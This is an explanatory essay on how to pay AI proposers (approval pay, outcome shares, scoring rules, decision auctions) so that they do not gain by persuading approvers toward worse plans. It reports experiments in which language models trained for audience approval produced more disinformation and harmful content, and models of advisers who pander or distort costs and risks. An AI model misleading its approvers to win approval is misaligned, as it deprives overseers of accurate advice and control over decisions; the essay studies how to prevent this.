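# Paying AI proposers a share of realized outcomes or scoring their forecasts: which scheme rewards persuasion?

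## The proposer, the approver and the ways to pay

Economists and computer scientists study how to pay an expert who knows more than the decision maker, so that the expert earns most by giving advice that serves the decision maker. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a company choosing between investing in solar energy and investing in wind. An expert can tell the company how likely each investment is to make a profit, or just recommend one. Either way, the company will see the result of only the investment it makes, so if it builds the wind farm, it won't learn what the solar plant would have earned.

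This limits what the company can pay for. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer model a firm that faces a major decision and can pay its expert based on what the expert predicted and what then happened, but not on what would have happened under another decision. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) points out that the firm also cannot check afterwards whether it missed something important about the options it turned down.

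The *proposer* is the expert, a person or an AI system, who recommends a plan and may forecast its results. The *approver*, whom economists call the "principal" or "decision maker", chooses which plan to carry out. The *status quo*, which economists call the outside option, is what happens if the approver accepts no plan. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who shares the approver's preferences, except that the adviser ignores what the status quo is worth to the approver. When the status quo is moderately valuable, this adviser slants the recommendation toward projects that will look good to the approver once recommended, even where both of them would do better with a different project.

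The AI version of the setting is the *open agency model*, which Eric Drexler proposed in *The Open Agency Model* (2023) as an alternative to a single AI agent that both makes plans and acts on them. Generative models produce many different plans on request, most of which are discarded immediately. Other models act as critics and help compare the rest. Separate agents then carry out the selected plan in small steps, under a budget and a schedule, while independent monitoring guides revisions. Drexler had large jobs in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He described roles, and one capable model could fill several of them. His follow-up article, *Role Architectures*, leaves the choice among plans to humans, with AI systems evaluating and explaining the options.

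This division of work doesn't settle how to reward the model that proposes. A reader of Drexler's article objected that even if every part of the system were mostly well behaved, the parts would still face pressure in the wrong direction, for instance toward winning a larger budget. The form of payment determines how strong that pressure is. For an AI system, "pay" usually means the training reward, which is the number that training adjusts the model to increase.

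### Approval pay

Suppose two proposers offer one plan each. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.5, plan B with probability 0.3, and the status quo with probability 0.2. Success is worth 1 to the approver and failure is worth 0, so each probability is also that choice's expected value. Only the proposers know these probabilities. The approver does best with A and loses 0.2 on average by choosing B instead.

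The simplest scheme is *approval pay*, a fixed reward, say 1, for having one's plan chosen, whatever happens afterwards. B's proposer then earns 1 if the approver picks B and nothing if the approver picks A, so it gains 1 by talking the approver out of the better plan. B's chance of success does not affect this gain, so the proposer would have just as much reason to press for B if that chance fell from 0.3 to 0.01. A's proposer pushes the better plan, but it would push just as hard if the two plans' chances of success were swapped. An approver who knows how the proposers are paid therefore learns nothing from the fact that each recommends its own plan.

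In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) predicted the same problem for AI advisers in a market. He argued that if developers measure success by demand for their systems' output, the most appealing advice will often be harmful, much as the news stories that draw the most attention are often false.

Some experimental evidence supports this. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated readers, played by another language model, chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the message that most readers preferred. One version of the training also taught the model to predict the readers' comments. The readers saw only the messages,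 so the training did not penalize a false claim unless it sounded false.

After the version of the training with comments, the trained Qwen model's social media posts beat the untrained model's in about 57.5 percent of contests. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, despite instructions to stay truthful. Under each version of the training, harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. Human readers also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

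However, winning and misleading did not always increase together. Without the comments, training barely increased Qwen's sales, yet misrepresentation in its pitches still rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. Llama's social media posts won more often after training but contained less disinformation. The experiment supports the claim that paying for approval does not protect honesty, but gives weaker support to the claim that each extra win comes from a lie.

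Approval pay can also be a plain instruction. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), the researchers told competing AI agents that they could win only if an evaluator adopted their proposal, and that the loser would get nothing and be removed from the platform.

To discount what interested proposers say, an approver needs some knowledge of how reliable they are. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people in long conversations learned how far to rely on an AI assistant when they saw the correct answers afterwards, but not otherwise. An approver is somewhere in between, because they see the true result only for the plan they approve.

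AI systems are also good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested them against opponents who included roughly the top tenth of 1,154 British crowd workers, picked by tournament and paid a bonus for their persuasive effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping assistant that only listed sponsored books first did not significantly change how often people chose them (26.8 percent did). When the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade, the share rose sharply. When offered a dollar in place of the book, the persuaded shoppers valued their choice at least as much as shoppers who had only seen the sponsored books listed first. The persuasion may have done them little harm, but this result also means that an approver cannot count on regret as a warning.

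### A share of the outcome, or a score for the forecast

One alternative is to pay for results. Chen and colleagues suggest offering a single expert a percentage of the realized profit and asking for a recommendation, so the expert earns most when the company does. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a similar solution, in which the firm gives its expert a fixed share at the outset.

With one expert whose recommendation the company always follows, these are nearly equivalent. With rival proposers they may differ, because someone has to decide what B's proposer receives when the approver carries out plan A. Under a *share if chosen*, only the proposer of the chosen plan gets a fraction of the realized value, so B's proposer gets nothing. Under a *common share*, every proposer gets a fraction of the realized value, whichever plan the approver chooses and even if the approver keeps the status quo.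 A share that the expert holds from the outset is a common share. The phrase "a share of the outcome" can mean either, but the answer to the question of persuasion depends on which is used, because a proposer with a common share profits from a rival's success, while a proposer with a share if chosen loses its whole payment when the rival wins.

The other option is to pay for accuracy. The proposer submits a *conditional forecast*, which gives the probability of each result if the approver carries out a given plan. A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns the forecast and the observed result into a payment. The rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected payment than the proposer's true probabilities, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one. Chen and colleagues note that paying five dollars for any forecast is proper. Such a payment gives the proposer no incentive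 to report truthfully, so the strict version is the useful one.

The best-known strictly proper rule is the *Brier score*, which uses the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Let $r$ be the reported probability of success, and let $x$ be 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. The squared gap is a penalty, so subtract it from 1 to get a payment:

$$1-(r-x)^2$$

Now suppose that the approver has already committed to plan B, so that nothing in the forecast can change what happens. B's proposer believes that the chance of success is 0.3. It might report that, or inflate the figure to 0.6 to make B sound better than A, or try something else:

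| Reported probability | Pay if B succeeds | Pay if B fails | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 (honest) | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The honest row, for example, comes from 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91. The result is general. If the forecaster's true belief is $p$, the expected payment from reporting $r$ is

$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2]+(1-p)\,[1-r^2] \;=\; 1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2.$$

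Only the last term depends on the report. It is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when $r=p$. The penalty is 0.09 for exaggerating from 0.3 to 0.6, and the same for understating from 0.3 to 0.

The calculation requires the approver's choice to be fixed beforehand, because forecast scores can be distorted when the advice determines which result anyone sees. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) discusses this problem. The calculation also assumes a risk-neutral forecaster, one who cares only about average pay. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) stresses that a rule that is proper for a risk-neutral forecaster need not be proper for a risk-averse one, and gives quadratic rules, which include the Brier score, as a common example.

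As the table shows, reporting 0.5 pays 0.75 whatever the outcome, which tempts anyone who dislikes risk. A forecaster whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its pay, and who believes 0.3, does best by reporting about 0.35. A known fix is to transform the payment so that satisfaction, rather than money, follows the score. For this forecaster, that means paying the square of the Brier payment. The approver must know the forecaster's attitude to risk to make this adjustment. Chen and colleagues assume risk neutrality and call it reasonable where the sums at stake are fairly small.

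### When pay rewards persuasion

To compare the schemes precisely, let $V(c)$ be the approver's expected value from choice $c$ (plan A, plan B or the status quo), according to the proposer's own beliefs. Let $W(c)$ be the proposer's expected pay if the approver makes that choice, given whatever forecasts the proposer must submit to bring it about.

A proposer's *gain from being chosen* is its expected pay if the approver carries out its plan, minus its expected pay if the approver does not. In symbols, it is $W$ of its own plan minus $W$ of whatever the approver would choose instead. A proposer has an *incentive to persuade* if there are two choices $c$ and $c'$ such that

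$$V(c)<V(c') \quad\text{and}\quad W(c)>W(c').$$

In words, the proposer can expect more pay from bringing about a choice that it believes to be worse for the approver.

Under approval pay, both proposers in the example gain 1 from being chosen, but only B's proposer has an incentive to persuade. Plan B is worse than plan A ($V(B)=0.3$ against $V(A)=0.5$), yet B's proposer is paid more when B is chosen ($W(B)=1$ against $W(A)=0$). A's proposer cannot raise its pay by steering the approver to a worse plan, because its own plan is the best one available. A gain from being chosen is therefore a reason for suspicion, but whether it does damage depends on whose plan is better.

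Sincere argument passes the test. If the proposer of A believes A is the best choice, it can argue for A at length and with great skill, because it believes the approver will be better off for being convinced. A proposer that sincerely overrates its plan also passes. It gives bad advice, but its pay did not reward it for going against its own beliefs.

A proposer can pass the test and still mislead. Drexler's 2019 report describes an adviser optimized to produce good results, which would have reason to distort its account of costs and risks so that a fallible client accepts the plan the adviser considers best. The adviser and the client want the same result, but the client ends up with a false picture and bears the consequences if the adviser was wrong. Drexler's remedy was to optimize advice for its results assuming the client follows it. A plan's expected value if carried out doesn't depend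 on how likely the client is to accept it, so such an adviser has nothing to gain by pushing the client to accept.

All of this assumes that proposers care only about their pay. An expert with a personal stake in the decision may misreport even under a scoring rule that would keep an expert with no such stake honest. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyzes this case.

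## A share of the outcome, paid only if the plan is chosen

Paying a proposer a share $s$ of the realized value only if its plan is chosen gives it a personal stake in the decision, even if it had none before. The realized value is never negative, so the payment isn't either, and the proposer gets nothing if the approver rejects its plan. A proposer that sees any chance of its plan succeeding therefore expects to earn more if the plan is chosen, however good the rival plan or the status quo is.

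In the example, B's proposer expects $0.3s$ if the approver carries out plan B and nothing if the approver carries out plan A:

$$V(B)=0.3<V(A)=0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad W(B)=0.3s>W(A)=0.$$

Paying a share only if the plan is chosen gives the proposer an incentive to persuade. B's proposer gains 0.3 of a share by displacing A, while the approver loses 0.2. If the share is 10 percent, the proposer gains 0.03 and the approver loses 0.18, after accounting for the share it pays under either plan. The incentive exists even without a rival proposer, since a lone proposer whose plan succeeds with probability 0.1 still gains by displacing a status quo that succeeds with probability 0.2.

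### Why bad plans still pay

Paying a share of the outcome does improve on paying for approval, which gives a proposer with several plans no reason to prefer the best one. With a share, a plan that succeeds 30 percent of the time earns the proposer thirty times as much on average as one that succeeds 1 percent of the time, so the proposer offers the better plan if the approver would accept either. The proposer also has no reason to push a plan it knows to be worthless, because that plan would earn it nothing.

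The low reward for a bad plan can deter its proposer from arguing for it, but only if persuasion takes effort or risks a penalty. Suppose that burden is as bad for the proposer as losing an amount $k$. B's proposer then stays quiet whenever $k$ is more than $0.3s$, whereas a fixed reward of $s$ for approval would keep it arguing until $k$ reached $s$. If $k$ is zero, any positive reward makes arguing worthwhile, so the proposer would still argue for B if its reward were $0.01s$ instead of $0.3s$.

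A's proposer also has more to gain from winning than B's does, so the better plan should get the stronger advocacy. Suppose each proposer's chance of winning equals its fraction of the total persuasion effort. If each adds effort until the expected gain no longer justifies more, their efforts will be in the ratio 5 to 3. The approver then carries out plan A 62.5 percent of the time and expects 0.425. Under approval pay, the two would make equal efforts and the approver would expect 0.4. Always choosing A would give 0.5, so paying a share of the outcome closes only a quarter of the gap between approval pay and always choosing the better plan.

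A scheme in which proposers can also lose money does better. Suppose the approver knows that the status quo succeeds with probability 0.2, and pays $s(x-0.2)$, where $x$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The proposer of the chosen plan receives $0.8s$ if it succeeds and owes $0.2s$ if it fails. Nobody would push a plan worse than the status quo, because its expected pay is negative. But B's proposer still expects $0.1s$ from displacing plan A, and nothing otherwise. To remove that gain, the approver would have to subtract A's success probability of 0.5 instead of 0.2, but only the proposers know that probability. Bidding among proposers is one way to find it.

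### When the approver knows the incentive

An approver who believes whatever the proposers say can lose the full 0.2. One who knows how the proposers are paid will discount what they say, which causes a different kind of damage. Economists call this *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are free to send and that the receiver can't check before deciding.

*Relational Influence* (Rantakari 2016) models a single proposer with one project, which is either mediocre or good. The proposer receives the project's value if the approver carries it out and nothing otherwise, and bears none of the cost. If the two deal with each other only once, no credible communication is possible, because the proposer would call the project good in either case. The approver knows this, so they learn nothing from the claim and have to decide as though there were no expert.

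A proposer with two projects can do better than this, because recommending one means giving up on the other. Che and colleagues analyzed this case. Their proposer receives the value of whichever project the approver carries out, and nothing if the approver keeps the status quo. Paying the proposer a fixed fraction of that value instead would not change its preferences, so the model covers a share paid only if a plan is chosen, where one proposer owns all the plans.

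In their worked example, project one is worth 1 or 7, and project two is worth 4 or 6. Each project's two possible values are equally likely, and the projects' values are independent. Only the proposer knows the actual values. The status quo is worth a known amount $b$.

Suppose the proposer honestly recommends the better project. Project one is better only when it is worth 7, so a recommendation for it is worth 7 to the approver. Project two is better whenever project one is worth 1, so a recommendation for project two is worth 5, the average of 4 and 6. If $b$ is at most 5, the approver accepts either recommendation and honesty works.

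If $b$ is a little above 5, the approver would reject project two. The proposer would then get nothing by recommending project two, so it would recommend project one even when project one was worth only 1. The approver would see that every recommendation was for project one, which is worth 4 on average, and would reject that too.

For $b$ between 5 and 5.5, there is a way for some information to get through. The approver always accepts project one, but accepts project two only a quarter of the time and otherwise keeps the status quo. The proposer then faces these expected payoffs:

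| Project one is worth | Project two is worth | Payoff from recommending one | Payoff from recommending two | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 1 | One |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 1.5 | One |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | Two |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Sometimes one, sometimes two |

In the last row the proposer is indifferent, and recommends the worse project, project one, with some probability $p$. Che and colleagues call this *pandering*. It raises the average value of project two on the occasions when the proposer does recommend it, because some of the cases in which it is worth only 4 drop out. The approver is willing to accept project two some of the time and reject it the rest only if a recommendation for it is worth exactly as much as the status quo, which determines $p$:

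$$\frac{6+4(1-p)}{2-p}=b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{2b-10}{b-4}.$$

At $b=5.25$, $p$ is 0.4. The last row comes up a quarter of the time, so the proposer recommends the worse project in one case out of ten, and the approver then gets 1 instead of 4. The approver's average payoff is 5.7. If the approver let the proposer decide, the proposer would always pick the better project and the approver would average 6.

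As the status quo improves up to $b=5.5$, pandering gets worse and the approver's average payoff falls. At $b=5.5$, the proposer recommends the worse project in two thirds of the cases in the last row, and the approver's average payoff is down to 5.5. Above that point, project one is no longer worth accepting either, so the approver keeps the status quo whatever the proposer recommends.

Promising honest rankings would leave the proposer worse off. An approver who trusted the ranking would accept project one but never project two, and the proposer would average 3.5, compared with about 4.1 with pandering at $b=5.25$. The proposer would even want a trusting approver to know about the pandering, since the approver would otherwise never accept project two.

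### Which project the proposer favors

In this example, the proposer panders toward project one even though project two has the higher average value, 5 against 4. The direction of pandering depends on how good each project looks once the approver hears that it beat the other. By that measure, project one is worth 7 and project two is worth 5, so project one is *conditionally better-looking*.

In their slides on the model, Che and colleagues illustrate this with two candidates for an academic job. The Stanford candidate's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 3, and the Ohio State candidate's anywhere between 1 and 3. Stanford's candidate is better on average, but if a hiring committee honestly reports that the Ohio candidate is better, the dean can infer a quality of about 2.67, compared with about 2.56 for a Stanford candidate who comes out ahead. This is because beating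 a strong rival is better evidence of quality than beating one who may well be weak. If the dean has a moderately attractive alternative use for the money, the committee will therefore lean toward Ohio in close cases, though it won't necessarily recommend Ohio more often overall.

The same pattern appears when values vary continuously, provided that a project never looks worse for beating the other by a wider margin. Suppose the values follow exponential distributions, in which low values are common and high ones rare, with averages of 1.5 for project one and 1 for project two. Che and colleagues' formulas imply that the proposer ranks the projects honestly if the status quo is worth at most 1.6. If it is worth 1.7, the approver accepts a recommendation of project two about 64 percent of the time, and the proposer recommends project two only when it is worth at least 1.56 times as much as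 project one. Above 1.8, the approver ignores all advice.

A proposer never gains by hiding a second project that it could prove exists, because a recommendation is more convincing when the recommended project has beaten an alternative. But the approver can be better off without some information. Information that helps compare the projects only with each other, and not with the status quo, makes one of them conditionally better-looking, which can cause pandering without benefiting the approver.

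### What commitment can repair

Much of the trouble in the example comes from the approver's freedom to reject project two after hearing the recommendation. If the approver could commit beforehand to accept project one always and project two slightly more than a quarter of the time, the proposer would strictly prefer to recommend project two when it is worth 4 and project one is worth 1. Pandering would disappear, and at $b=5.25$ the approver would average about 6.09, compared with 5.7 without the commitment. However, the approver would sometimes have to carry out project two when they would rather keep the status quo.

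This complete cure depends on the values being either high or low. With continuous values, some cases are always close, and any difference between the two acceptance probabilities changes the recommendation to the worse project in a few of them. The approver still wants such a difference. Starting from accepting everything, an approver who becomes slightly less willing to accept project two gains each time the status quo replaces a project that is worth less than it on average. The harm from pandering is much smaller at first, because recommendations change only where the projects were almost equally good. Che and colleagues prove, under a mild technical condition, that the best mechanism without transfers (further payments between the two sides) lessens pandering but does not remove it.

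An approver who can't commit to such a precise rule could let an intermediary decide, choosing one who values the status quo somewhat less than they do. Letting the proposer decide eliminates pandering, and Che and colleagues show that this is better than listening to advice whenever the advice involves pandering. But some projects that are worse than the status quo will then be carried out, and an approver who wants to keep control over an AI system's plans will have given up that control.

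There is some laboratory evidence that people pander. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh had experts recommend one of two actions to a decision maker who could also reject both. The experts earned a fixed commission if the decision maker took either action, so they were paid for approval and not with a share of the outcome. Suppose one action is worth 20 percent more when it is the good one than the other is when that one is good. In the paper's theory, an expert with equal commissions and no dislike of lying will then recommend the more valuable action in a fifth of the cases where the other is better.

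Most participants were somewhat reluctant to lie, so the researchers tested the direction of the effect, not its exact size. Experts were significantly more likely to recommend the action that the decision maker already favored, and decision makers discounted that advice. When experts had a known bias, decision makers discounted their advice slightly more than they should have. When the bias was uncertain, biased experts lied more, and even unbiased experts distorted their advice by recommending the opposite action to look impartial. Decision makers did not seem to discount that distortion enough. This is a reason to tell the approver exactly how the proposers earn their pay.

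### Rivals with one plan each

When each proposer has its own plan, a proposer gets nothing if the approver chooses a rival's plan, just as it would if the approver kept the status quo. Che and colleagues expected competition to make pandering worse for this reason. They suggested that an approver might do better with fewer proposers, but left the analysis to later work.

*Competitive cheap talk* (Li, Rantakari and Yang, 2016) studies two proposers who each know the return on their own project. The approver must carry out exactly one of the projects. Each proposer is biased toward its own project but also shares some of the approver's interest in picking the better one. Under these conditions, a proposer can credibly report that its return lies within a certain range, such as "high" or "low", but not the exact figure.

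A proposer would always shade an exact figure upward a little, to win the cases where the rival's project is only slightly better. Moving up a category is riskier because it could displace a much better project, and the proposer cares about that too. Li and colleagues found that reducing one proposer's bias makes both proposers' reports more precise. In the equilibrium that is best for the approver, the less biased proposer effectively decides which project goes ahead and uses at least as many categories as the other. Handing the decision to one proposer leads to essentially the same outcomes as having both report at once.

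This result supports a share if chosen less than it may seem to, because it depends on each proposer caring about the rival's success, and a share if chosen gives it no reason to. Suppose B's proposer were also paid when plan A succeeded, at 60 percent of the rate it receives for its own plan. It would expect $0.6\times0.5s=0.3s$ from letting A go ahead, the same as it expects from displacing A. Above 60 percent, it would prefer A. A share if chosen pays it nothing for A's success, so it prefers its own plan however good A is.

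Schmidbauer (2016), in *Multi-period competitive cheap talk with very biased experts*, analyzed the case with a rate of zero. Each proposer observes the quality of its own project and receives a payoff equal to that quality if the approver adopts the project, or nothing if the approver adopts a rival's. With a single round of decisions, every proposer recommends its own project regardless of quality, and the approver learns nothing. Economists call this a *babbling* equilibrium.

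Proposers can become somewhat more honest if the approver can reject every project and wait for new ones. A proposer with a poor project may then prefer not to recommend it, because adopting it would end the process and a better project might come along in the next round. For example, suppose a single proposer's projects are equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 1, and everyone values a payoff in the next round at 80 percent of the same payoff now. The proposer recommends only projects with a quality above 0.5. The approver's average payoff is 0.625, compared with 0.5 from accepting the first project.

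A rival weakens this restraint, since holding back is pointless if the approver adopts the rival's project in the meantime. In Schmidbauer's model with $n$ proposers, the threshold $t$ above which each recommends its project satisfies

$$t=\frac{\delta F(t)^{n-1}}{1-\delta F(t)^{n}}\int_t^\infty \theta\,dF(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is a project's quality, $F(t)$ is the chance that a project is no better than $t$, and $\delta$ is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. The factor $F(t)^{n-1}$ is the chance that all the rivals hold back as well, and it shrinks with every additional rival. With quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and two proposers, the equation would require $t^2=(2-\delta)/\delta$. That is more than 1 for any $\delta$ below 1, so no such threshold exists. Adding one competitor destroys all the information that a single proposer would have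 given, however patient both of them are.

Competition does less damage when most projects are either very poor or very good. A proposer with a poor project can then expect its rivals to have poor ones too, and the next round may bring something excellent. Schmidbauer calculated the results for one distribution of this kind, with $\delta=0.7$:

| Number of proposers | Quality above which they recommend | Approver's average payoff |
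|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.484 | 0.691 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.568 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0.500 |

Adding a second proposer helps the approver because a good project turns up sooner. From the third onward, the loss of honesty outweighs the time saved. With five or more, every proposer would describe its project as the best possible, so their claims carry no information and the approver might as well pick at random. An approver who is patient enough does best by listening to one proposer and ignoring the others.

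Repeated dealings can also keep a single proposer honest. In Rantakari's model, the approver learns the true value of each project the two parties carry out and can stop trusting a proposer that exaggerated. A patient enough proposer then tells the truth. A less patient one needs a reward for admitting that a project is mediocre, so the approver carries out some mediocre projects at a loss or promises the proposer more influence over later decisions. If the approver rejects a strong recommendation, it never learns whether the recommendation was honest, so in the best arrangement it trusts the proposer somewhat less afterward, even though the proposer may have told the truth.

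Rantakari assumes that carrying out a project reveals exactly how good it was. An approver who sees only success or failure learns much less. Suppose B's proposer claims that its plan has a 50 percent chance of success, the same as A's, when the true chance is 30 percent. A failure is then only 1.4 times as likely as it would be if the claim were true. The approver would typically have to carry out about 36 plans like B, each worse than A, before the results were twenty times as likely under the true chance as under the claimed one.

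## Removing the gain from being chosen: common shares and bidding

Paying a proposer a share of the outcome only if its proposal is chosen rewards persuasion, because losing proposers get nothing however well the approver does. The approver can change this and still pay for results, either by giving the losing proposers a share too or by making the winner pay to be chosen.

### A share for every proposer

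With a common share of size $s$, B's proposer expects $0.5s$ if the approver carries out plan A and $0.3s$ if B displaces it, so the proposer would lose $0.2s$ by displacing A. In general, the proposer's expected payment from a choice $c$ is $W(c)=sV(c)$, where $V(c)$ is the expected value of the outcome. A choice that is worse for the approver always pays the proposer less, so the proposer never has an incentive to persuade the approver to make it.

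The approver can give different proposers different fractions, but each proposer's fraction must be the same whichever plan is chosen. Paying a reduced rate for rivals' plans isn't enough. If B's proposer received 80 percent of its usual rate when a rival's plan was chosen, it would let plan A win, but it would still argue for B over a plan that succeeds with probability 0.35.

The share must also pay out on the status quo, because keeping it is one of the choices. A lone proposer whose plan succeeds with probability 0.1 then expects to lose $0.1s$ by displacing a status quo that succeeds with probability 0.2. If the share paid only on the proposer's own plan, the proposer would expect to gain $0.1s$.

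Paying the proposer on the status quo also removes the pandering in Che and colleagues' worked example. With a status quo worth 5.25, the proposer would recommend keeping it when the two projects were worth 1 and 4, and would otherwise recommend the better project. The approver would average about 6.31 before paying the share, compared with 5.7 under pandering and 6 if the proposer decided.

A common share is expensive when there are many proposers. Ten proposers with 10 percent each would take everything. In the two-plan example, two proposers with 10 percent each would receive a total of 0.1 on average, leaving the approver 0.4. The approver can recover some of this by subtracting a fixed amount from each proposer's pay, whatever happens. Subtracting the status quo's $0.2s$ from each cuts the total from 0.1 to 0.06 without changing the incentives, but the proposers then owe money after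 a failure. A training reward costs the approver nothing, but sharing it can still weaken each proposer's reason to search for better plans.

### Experts with different evidence

Oesterheld and Conitzer design a more general scheme for experts who each hold a different piece of evidence. Each expert reports its evidence and recommends an action for every combination of evidence that the others might report. It also forecasts the others' evidence and how well its recommendations would turn out. The approver looks up each expert's recommendation for the evidence the others reported, and follows the majority. It then pays each expert by a *decision scoring rule*, a formula for paying an expert whose report also determines the action. The rule must be one that would keep a single expert honest. The simplest such rule pays a fixed share of the realized value, so the common share is a special case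 of this scheme.

In the two-plan example, each proposer's evidence is its own plan's chance of success. Honest proposers report 0.5 and 0.3, and each recommends the plan with the higher figure, so both recommend A. If B's proposer reports 0.6 instead, A's proposer follows the same rule and recommends B. The approver may then carry out B, which would lower the expected pay of B's proposer from $0.5s$ to $0.3s$.

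Honest reporting is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning no expert can gain by changing its report while the others keep theirs. Every expert's pay depends on which action is chosen. The honest experts' rules pick the best action for the evidence they receive, so giving them false evidence can only make that choice worse.

Fixed shares can also produce bad equilibria. Suppose three experts with fixed shares all recommend plan B regardless of the evidence. If one switched to honesty, the other two would still form a majority, so nobody gains by switching alone, even though all three would earn more if they switched together.

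Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that no expert's pay may rise as the approver's results get worse. An expert paid that way would recommend the worst action available, which in the example would be the status quo. The result covers cases where the other experts' reports don't rule out any belief this expert could hold about which action is best and what would follow from it.

This rules out *short-selling*, which means selling shares one doesn't own in order to profit when their value falls. If the approver cancels bets against a plan when it rejects that plan, a critic who has bet against plan B can profit only if the approver chooses B. The critic then has a reason to keep quiet about B's flaws until the approver has committed, even though the bet was meant to reward exposing them.

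Experts who can't affect the decision are an exception. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the first of two experts sometimes knows the best action for certain, and the approver always follows that expert's recommendation. The approver can then pay the second expert a Brier score for forecasting the result. A forecaster who predicted failure earns more if the plan fails, but can't get a bad plan chosen.

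Experts with useless information still get paid. If a third proposer joined with a plan that succeeds one time in a hundred, it would expect $0.5s$, as much as A's proposer. In a prediction market, where traders bet on an event by buying and selling, a trader who agrees with the market price expects to earn nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the approver can't reproduce this when the advice determines the decision. If two pieces of evidence lead an expert to the same expectations about the approver's results and the others' reports, reporting either one must pay the same on average, even if only one of them changes the decision. If changing the decision earned a bonus, an expert with useless evidence could claim to have evidence that changes it.

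They see only one way around this, which is to base each expert's pay on how much the approver would have paid beforehand for its information. The approver would then need some idea of what each expert is likely to know. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the case where the approver never finds out what information each expert could get or what it would cost the expert to get it.

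### Sincere but wrong

A common share doesn't stop a proposer from arguing for a bad plan that it believes in. Suppose B's proposer thinks that B's chance of success is 0.6, when it is really 0.3. It expects to gain $0.1s$ by displacing A, so it will argue as hard as a proposer whose plan really is better. If it persuades the approver, the approver loses 0.2 and the proposer loses $0.2s$, but neither finds this out before the decision.

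Sincerity may even make bad advice more convincing. An approver who knows that the proposer has a common share has good reason to believe that the advice is sincere, and may forget that it can still be wrong. The common share also does not penalize exaggeration itself. A proposer that rightly believes its plan is the best could report a 90 percent chance of success instead of 50 percent and receive the same pay.

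The honest equilibrium doesn't cover overconfident proposers, because Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the experts start from the same beliefs and differ only in their evidence. An overconfident proposer draws the wrong conclusion from its evidence. To discourage such a proposer, the approver would have to make it risk something on its own estimate, as bidding does.

### Bidding for the decision

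In a *decision auction*, proposers bid for the right to decide what the approver does. A forum post, *on impact certificates*, describes a simple version. The approver auctions one share in option A and one in option B, goes ahead with the option whose share sells for more, and refunds the other buyer. Later, the approver pays the remaining shareholder according to how well the decision turned out.

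Suppose now that the highest bidder wins, pays the second-highest bid, and receives the full value of the outcome. The approver also sets a *reserve price*, the lowest price it will accept, equal to the status quo's value of 0.2. If every bid is below that, the approver keeps the status quo.

A's proposer bids 0.5 and B's bids 0.3, so A's proposer wins and pays 0.3. It receives 1 if the plan succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it nets 0.2 on average. To beat A, B's proposer would have to bid more than 0.5. It would then pay 0.5 for a plan worth 0.3, and lose 0.2 on average.

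Each bidder does best by bidding what its plan is worth, whatever its rivals bid. Its own bid affects whether it wins, but the price depends only on the other bids and the reserve. Bidding the plan's value therefore makes it win exactly when the plan is worth more than the price. If the winner paid its own bid instead, a bidder would do better to guess the highest competing bid and offer slightly more. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* describes this difference between the two auctions.

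An approver who sells only a fraction $s$ of the value can multiply the bids and the reserve by $s$. The table compares what B's proposer can then expect with its expected pay under the other schemes:

| Scheme | Expected pay if A goes ahead | Expected pay if B displaces A | Gain from displacing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share if chosen | 0 | $0.3s$ | $0.3s$ |
| Share if chosen, minus the status quo's value | 0 | $0.1s$ | $0.1s$ |
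| Common share | $0.5s$ | $0.3s$ | $-0.2s$ |
| Second-price auction | 0 | $-0.2s$ | $-0.2s$ |

The auction charges B's proposer for the value of the plan it displaces, which the approver couldn't have calculated without A's bid. It also leaves the approver with more than common shares would. If the approver sells 10 percent of the outcome, it keeps 0.45 on average from plan A and collects 0.03 from the winner, for a total of 0.48. Two common shares of 10 percent would leave it 0.4.

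The approver chooses by bid and doesn't need to read a case for either plan, so the proposers have nobody to persuade before the decision. But if the approver collects bids and then chooses the plan with the better argument, proposers can gain from persuasion again. The bids no longer decide who wins, so A's proposer has no particular reason to bid 0.5. If A's proposer bids nothing, B's proposer can win by making the better argument, pay only the reserve price of 0.2, and gain 0.1.

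If success is a matter of judgment, persuasion can also be rewarded after the decision, because the winner gains when the approver believes the plan went well. Under a common share, every proposer would gain from that belief. In a decision auction, the losers don't profit from a flattering assessment, so they could give a second opinion.

### Collusion

Suppose A's proposer pays B's proposer to stay out of the auction. A's proposer then pays the reserve price of 0.2 instead of 0.3. The approver loses 0.1 in income if it sells the whole outcome, but still carries out the better plan.

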